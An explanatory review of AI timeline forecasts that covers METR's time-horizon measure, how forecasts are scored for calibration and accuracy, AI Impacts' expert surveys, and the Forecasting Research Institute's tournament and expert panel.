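# Expert forecasts of AI timelines and the assumption of rapid automation in research and manufacturing

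## What a timeline forecast says and how it can be scored

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the cognitive work people do, or transformative AI, which would affect the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. People have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and informed people still disagree by decades. Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI can take over research and how fast anyone can then build the factories, robots, chips and power plants that a transformed economy would need.

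### A distribution over dates

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated capability arrives. Forecasters usually publish only a few points on it. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from hundreds of people, gave on average a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The year 2033 is the median, not a prediction that AGI will arrive that year. The forecast puts a quarter of the probability between the two dates and half after 2033, but these two points do not show how much later AGI might arrive.

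The tails of a forecast, the thin ends of its distribution, can matter more than the median. Two forecasters could both have a median of 2035 while one gives a 5% chance of AGI before 2030 and the other gives 25%. A government deciding whether to prepare by 2030 would act very differently on the two forecasts, though headlines giving only the median would be identical. The late tail matters too. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular timeline forecasts, gave a 60% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance that it would happen later or never. His model's estimates were 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

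The date also depends on how a forecast defines AGI. The Metaculus question requires general robotic abilities, so slow progress in robotics delays its AGI date even if AI can already do most office work. But 80,000 Hours also finds the definition too lax, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A forecast can also be conditional. Halstead's numbers come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), in which the three forecasters say explicitly that they now forecast what happens if things go "as fast as is technically feasible". This excludes, for example, government intervention to slow AI down. They admit that they were unclear about this before, because their supplementary material implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of them were assuming there would be none.

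A reader who wants to turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one needs two more probabilities: the chance that the condition holds, and the chance of the outcome if it doesn't. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, which is fifteen percentage points below the no-slowdown forecast even though the beliefs about the technology are the same. The no-slowdown forecast is also harder to prove wrong, because a slowdown would leave it untested.

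### The chain of assumptions

Most forecasts of rapid change assume the same sequence. AI first automates coding and then AI research, because so much of that research consists of writing and running code. Faster research produces AI that can do other cognitive work, and that AI designs and runs the machines that automate physical production. The scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, has a superhuman coder, an automated AI researcher and superintelligence arriving within months of each other.

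The AI Futures Project defines a milestone for each of the cognitive steps. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the next milestone, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's model has no step for physical production, so its dates are not forecasts of when the economy will be transformed. Halstead notes that the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and any unprecedented speed-up in making computing hardware.

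A hypothetical schedule shows how a delay at one stage affects later dates. Suppose AI automates coding at the start of 2028, AI research a year later and the remaining cognitive work a year after that, and that building factories, robots and power plants takes another five years. The economy is then transformed in 2035. If automating AI research takes three years instead of one, that date moves to 2037. If the building takes fifteen years instead of five, it moves to 2045, and the dates for the earlier stages don't change. Two forecasters can therefore agree on when coding will be automated but differ by ten years on when the economy will be transformed.

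In practice, a delay at one stage need not push back the final date by the same amount. Companies can start building robot factories before AI has automated research, in which case a delay in research may not affect the final date. The delay can also push that date back by more than its own length if the builders were counting on better AI to speed them up.

When a forecast depends on several steps in a row, uncertainty about the length of each step adds delay, so a forecaster who adds up the median lengths will predict too early a date. Suppose there are four steps, each with a median length of one year and the long right tail of an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely at every moment. If the steps are independent, the median for the whole chain is about 5.3 years, not four, because each step can finish at most a year ahead of its median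 but can run over by many years.

### The time horizon measure

Many forecasters judge how far along the coding step is by the time horizon, a measure that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they need, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each AI, it fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to the human working time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon; an 80% horizon is shorter, because it demands more reliability. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon cannot necessarily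 do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which is growth of nearly seven times a year.

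The measure's reliability is disputed. The growth rate seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves are less certain. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set and used estimates for the rest. It marks any horizon above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

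Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) objects that benchmark-based estimates don't match performance on real work. He compares a benchmark-based estimate of the 80% horizon in September 2026, 26.7 hours, with figures from inside OpenAI. The benchmark estimate was 133 times as long, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Anyone who extrapolates the benchmark trend to predict when research will be automated has to explain that gap.

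### Calibration, accuracy and coverage

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. An accurate forecaster also gives high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that do not. Someone who answers 50% to every question, on a list where half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts do not show which events are more likely than others.

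The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts for a single year:

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI passes a named coding test | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A company opens a factory without human workers | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
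| World output of AI chips doubles | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens. On average, picking each probability at random between 0% and 100% scores about 0.33, and flipping a coin to choose either 0% or 100% scores 0.5. The score for random guessing also depends on the format of the question. If a survey asks for the dates by which an event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, those are the only three probabilities available, and choosing among them at random scores 0.36 on average.

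So the invented forecaster did better than chance. But if that one factory had opened, the score would have been 0.30, worse than answering 50% to every question. Judging a forecaster's skill takes many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same thing. If AI progress is faster than expected one year, most of twenty AI forecasts for that year will miss in the same direction, so they don't count as twenty separate tests.

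Many forecasts are ranges, which can be scored by interval coverage, or how often the outcome falls inside the range. A forecaster's 80% confidence ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Muehlhauser (2016) collected early AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, including some that can now be checked. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity, "c. 1994 ± 10". No such machine existed by the end of that range in 2004. Good gave no probability for the range, so one can record the miss but not say how overconfident he was. The AI pioneer John McCarthy said that it could happen in "four to 400 years", a range that may well contain the truth but is too wide to help anyone plan.

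Even a precise forecast is hard to score when the outcome can't be measured precisely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that less than two months later METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, against roughly five for the previous leader. She already thought her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval on the new measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her range of 15 to 40 hours. Nearly all of her range also lies above 16 hours, where METR no longer trusts its task set.

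### Judging forecasts whose dates lie far ahead

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet. Halstead's 60% forecast for automated coding by January 2030 will have a squared error of 0.16 if it happens by then and 0.36 if it doesn't. Until a forecast can be scored, readers can judge it only indirectly, by checking how the same forecasters did on near-term questions, whether their model is sound, and whether the mechanism they assume can already be observed.

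Near-term results are the most objective of these, but they are limited evidence of long-range accuracy. 80,000 Hours points out that superforecasters, people selected for proven accuracy on short-range questions, showed their skill on current events, and that it may not carry over to radically new developments decades away. Questions that resolve within a year or two also mostly concern what AI models can do, which is only the start of the chain of assumptions. A forecaster who has been right about coding has shown little about their ability to predict how long it takes to build power plants.

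Readers can examine a model today, but experts often disagree about the inputs that matter most. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model and reports that one of them, which governs whether the growth of time horizons itself speeds up, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters commonly respond by using their judgement to adjust the model's output. An earlier version of the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Eli Lifland adjusted this to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he thought the correction had been right, but by November he and his colleagues expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

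The forecasters had changed their minds mainly because of a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

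An event in the 4% tail is a good reason to suspect the model, though it does not on its own prove that the forecaster is badly calibrated, since about one in 25 events should fall there. The group looked for what was wrong with its model. It also changed its forecasts substantially because of a single study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several readings. Outsiders assessing the November forecasts therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

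## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled the field at large, whereas the AI Futures Project's dates are the judgement of a handful of people. For its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI Impacts asks people who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do various kinds of work. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the latest round, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions have stayed almost the same, but each round draws a new sample, so a change in the answers can reflect different respondents as well as changed opinions.

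### The four rounds

AI Impacts' main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. A separate question is about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

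The 2016 respondents had all published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. They expected the automation of every occupation much later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that first round, reports their median answers for full automation as a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years.

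For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences the previous year. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 2060, a shift of one year from the survey six years earlier. The 50% date for all occupations was 2164.

The next round came fourteen months later, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) extended the survey to six publication venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They offered each person $50, and 15% answered, a somewhat lower rate than in 2016. The 50% date for all tasks was now 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022, with a 10% chance by 2027. For all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, 48 years earlier than in 2022, with a 10% chance by 2037. The wider sample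 does not seem to explain the shift, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave very similar answers to the rest.

Forecasts for individual tasks barely changed in the same period. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both years, and the 50% date moved earlier by one year on average, though for 11 tasks it moved later. Yet respondents cut their estimate of the wait for machines that can do everything by about a third, so they apparently do not base that estimate on their forecasts for individual tasks.

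AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts moved earlier again. But the answers were almost two years old when published, and time horizons grow nearly fiftyfold in two years at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured. Even the latest round therefore reflects what researchers thought before most of the progress that now shapes the debate.

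Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent poll in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That headline result is a policy preference and gives no date. It matters for timelines mainly because forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown also assume that such preferences will have little effect.

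### Why the dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later, and the gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they do not know the cause.

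The order of the questions may partly explain the gap between forecasts for "every task" and forecasts for all occupations. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then asked respondents to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Respondents who have just thought about specific jobs have concrete obstacles in mind, while those who read "every task" may not. If so, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people gave different answers about the same event because it was presented differently.

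Expecting a disaster probably doesn't explain why respondents placed occupations later than tasks, even though only the tasks question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that respondents who stated probabilities gave, on average, a 55% chance that all tasks would be automated within 40 years and a 25% chance that all occupations would be within 50. If a disruption would prevent automation altogether and nothing else separates the two questions, its probability d must satisfy (1 − d) × 0.55 = 0.25, so d is about 55%. Respondents would have to think a disruption more likely than not, even if a war or a collapse in research funding could count as one.

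Another possible explanation is that people include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest this based on their own trials of the questions. If it fully explained the 69-year gap, the gap would be the field's estimate of how far robotics lags behind office work, which would be important for economic forecasts. But the respondents' examples count against it. The occupations they named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). They also didn't regard manual tasks as the hardest. They gave AI an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years, and of being able to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22.

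Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would happen rather than when it would be possible, despite the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also mistakenly describes the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment.

The respondents may instead have had no consistent view to report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, headed his discussion of the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". The results contain at least one more contradiction of this kind. Respondents put an even chance of machines doing every task 24 years away, but they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which is one of those tasks. One could argue, however, that a problem no human has solved isn't among the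 tasks of human workers. AI actually took about three years to solve such a problem.

Framing and inconsistency explain the 69-year gap better than physical work does. They also fit the large effect, described below, of changing only the format of a question. The gap is not an expert estimate of how long factories and robots will take once AI has mastered cognitive work.

### From three answers to one curve

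No respondent ever drew a probability distribution. Each gave three numbers per question, in one of two formats that AI Impacts assigned at random. Half of them stated the number of years until they would give a milestone a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half stated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for the tasks question, because of an old mistake that AI Impacts kept for consistency). These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

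| Question | Respondents who stated years | Respondents who stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Asking researchers for probabilities instead of years doubles the time they forecast until machines have an even chance of doing every task, from 20 years to 40. Grace and colleagues find the same doubling after processing the answers, from 17 years to 34. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

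To combine the answers, they first fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This is a family of skewed curves, often used for waiting times, with one parameter for shape and one for scale. Let F(t) be the probability on the curve that the milestone arrives within t years, and let the three points be (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃). They choose the curve that minimises the sum of the squared gaps, (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))². They then average the respondents' curves, so the combined probability for 2040, for example, is the mean of the individual probabilities for 2040. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

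Adamczewski found that the combined result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three of each person's answers. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Most of the original fits were acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% of cases the curve barely reflected one of the person's answers. For example, one respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%.

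The averaging matters more, because it produces a curve that is flatter than most of the curves that went into it. Suppose three people give a milestone a 5%, a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2060. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. In the early years a few confident people pull the mean up, and in the far future a few who think the milestone will never come hold it down. For all occupations, the mean reaches 20% in 2051 but does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski's histograms for 2080 and 2100 show one cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. The published date of 2116 is when the mean reaches 50%, and probably few people in either cluster would have chosen it.

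Other ways of averaging the forecasts have problems. A mean of the years is useless because some respondents answered "never", which AI Impacts coded as 100 million years. The geometric mean of the odds gives extreme forecasts more weight than the ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the result, and many respondents gave such answers. Adamczewski chose the median, but reported very low confidence that it is an improvement. Using the median leaves the 50% dates for tasks and for occupations close to the published ones and mainly narrows the spread around them.

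Adamczewski's most consequential choice was to pool the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, on the ground that they are two versions of one question. The pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The same survey can therefore yield a 50% date for full automation of 2047 from the question about tasks, 2116 from the question about occupations, or 2073 from both. The pooled date could still be wrong, because if one of the questions misleads people, half of the data is misleading. His reason for pooling was practical. He looked at 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for full automation. Six of those quoted only the date for tasks, and one quoted both dates.

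Respondents also disagree widely, which a single curve does not show. The middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. Many did not realise how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked people how far their view on when AI could do all tasks differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% "A lot".

### What researchers expect once AI does the research

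Scenarios of rapid change depend on what happens after AI takes over research, which AI Impacts has asked about in surveys since 2016. The surveys present the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.

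Respondents also answered a more direct question about how likely global technological progress is to speed up dramatically after machines can do every task. In all three rounds, the median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Respondents gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within the same two years. The typical respondent thus expected a great acceleration eventually but doubted that it would be sudden. These opinions barely changed while the forecast date for machines doing every task moved fourteen years earlier, so they seem to reflect a general attitude to the idea more than a response to evidence about AI.

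The answers are also only loosely comparable with *AI 2027*, where superintelligence follows the automation of AI research within months. The surveys measure time from the point when machines can do every task, including physical ones. In most fast scenarios, AI research has already accelerated by then.

Another question bears on how much additional researchers, human or artificial, would speed up AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if a given input had been halved. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. Taken at face value, these answers imply that a vast workforce of AI researchers would be limited by computing power. But so many respondents said that halving an input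 would have eliminated either none of the progress or all of it that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

### How the 2016 forecasts for particular tasks turned out

The long-range dates are untested, but the 2016 respondents also made forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit or transcribing speech. Levermore (*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, 2023) checked these forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He used the median answers of the respondents who had stated years. The survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so he allowed a year for the work and scored the forecasts of what would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey. He counted a task as achieved only if an AI had publicly done it.

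He judged that 10 of the 32 had happened, while the forecasts implied about nine. He first published a Brier score of 0.19 and later corrected it to about 0.21. The corrected score is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and much better than the 0.36 for random guessing in this format.

Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI achieved, would also have scored about 0.21. Overall, the experts therefore did no better than a person who knew how many tasks AI would achieve but not which ones. The comparison is unfair to the experts because nobody knew that share in 2016. Levermore's method also partly explains the result. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he rounded down and scored them as if they had said 10% within five and a half years. This turned 24 of the 32 forecasts into 10%.

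The experts did have some sense of which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, however, and his counts give an average of about 0.27 across all possible shuffles, which is still clearly worse than 0.21.

To test whether the forecasts were biased towards early or late dates, Levermore lengthened and shortened all the waiting times. In his original scoring, lengthening them by a factor of 1.2 worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.25, while shortening them by the same factor worsened it only to 0.21. A factor of 1.5 in either direction gave a score of 0.26 or 0.27. The unadjusted forecasts scored best, and if they were biased at all, they were probably a little late.

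The result depends on debatable rulings about which tasks had been achieved. Levermore's 90% confidence range for the number achieved was 7 to 15. A count of 7 would mean the experts had been slightly too optimistic about AI, and a count of 15 would mean they had been much too cautious. He thought his count was more likely too low than too high, since labs may have capabilities they have not shown in public. AI had advanced faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, but more slowly at playing games and in robotics. In a forecast that runs from automated coding to automated factories, the first step was therefore ahead of the experts' expectations in early 2023, and the last step was behind them.

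Levermore finished just before GPT-4 came out. Since then, the forecasts that missed seem mostly to have predicted advances too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

### Who answers, and what they know

Five out of six people who received the 2023 invitation did not take part. If researchers with strong opinions about advanced AI were more willing to respond, the results are skewed. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% is a respectable response rate for a survey sent to some 20,000 people, where about 10% is typical. A similar 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. The 2023 rate is respectable, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

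Her other replies are stronger. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily use their opinions to decide whether to take part. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how far people strongly worried about AI could have swayed the overall results. Among respondents who had given the subject little thought, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

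However, the comparison with people who had given the subject little thought is about risk, so it does not show that the dates are unbiased. The clearest evidence about the dates comes from where researchers studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for this would make the combined date only about one year earlier, even if half of the people invited had studied in Asia.

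The choice of whom to invite may introduce a larger bias. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published papers, which leaves out staff at AI companies whose work is secret. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier labs. If lab staff know more because they see unreleased systems, a survey of published researchers will give dates that are too late. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join those labs, and 25 interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

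One objection to these surveys is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, note that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subject, and count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of their results. But they also point out that the average of many rough guesses can be quite accurate. AI Impacts adds that governments have to act on some guess, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the people in charge.

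Averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, though. It does not remove the effect of the question format, which pushes a whole group of respondents in the same direction. A thousand more respondents would make the average more precise without showing whether 17 or 34 years is more accurate.

The respondents' lack of expertise in economics matters most for the occupations question. Machines must do each job "more cheaply" than people, so the answer depends on what robots, chips and electricity will cost, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of those costs. The question also leaves out the time needed to mass-produce the machines. An occupation would count as automatable in the survey once a single working design undercut human wages, even if the factories to produce it took another twenty years to build.

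## Forecasting tournaments and repeated expert panels

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round of its survey and pays respondents the same however accurate their forecasts are, so they have little incentive to forecast carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to avoid both problems. In 2022 it ran a tournament that rewarded accuracy, and since June 2025 it has put new questions to the same panel of experts about once a month. Both projects also include superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament on world politics.

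### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, some covering the next few years and others the rest of the century. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among them, but its earlier *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

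Participants went through four stages over the four months. They discussed the questions in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share information that others lacked, whereas an ordinary contest would have rewarded keeping it secret.

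The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast well over a few years hold particular views about the long run. If they do, their long-range forecasts might deserve more trust.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that occurred:

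| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought these four results unlikely, but the superforecasters gave each a lower probability than the experts did. The ratio between the two groups' probabilities measures how strongly a result favours one group over the other. For the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, the ratio is about 3.7 to one in favour of the experts. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but the evidence that the experts understood AI better is much weaker than that.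 The results were not independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated progress on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

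The climate questions matter for AI timelines because they concern equipment that somebody has to finance, build and run, which makes them more like the last steps of an economic transformation than the Olympiad is. Two technologies are too few to establish that forecasters are generally too optimistic about heavy equipment, but they are a reason not to assume that people who were too cautious about software will also be too cautious about factories.

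Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the level of the bottom 3%.

The typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so its overall success is a poor guide to forecasting AI. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and the median did not beat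 the trend rule.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy may still matter for long-range judgement, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and people could score well on many of the others by expecting little change. But the results do not support using a forecaster's short-range record to defend their long-range forecasts.

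Other questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their answers don't reflect later events. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute plans to question the same people every month for at least three years, repeating some questions to see how their views change.

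*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry group work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The panel thus includes two kinds of expert whom AI Impacts' surveys largely miss: economists, and AI company staff who don't publish their work.

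The institute had difficulty recruiting company staff, however. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on its recruitment lists, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists and 11% of the policy specialists. People from the leading AI labs made up 18% of the group the institute wanted to represent but only 8% of respondents to the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many work on the risks of AI, made up 14% of the target group and 28% of the respondents.

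Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights for one characteristic after another (age, employer, education and so on) until the weighted sample roughly matches the target group on all of them. This barely changed the main results. But raking can't correct for differences that the institute did not record. If the lab staff who have time for surveys expect slower progress than their busier colleagues, giving more weight to those who responded won't make up for the missing opinions.

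Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Superforecasters are paid half as much. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, compared with 90 minutes for the median superforecaster.

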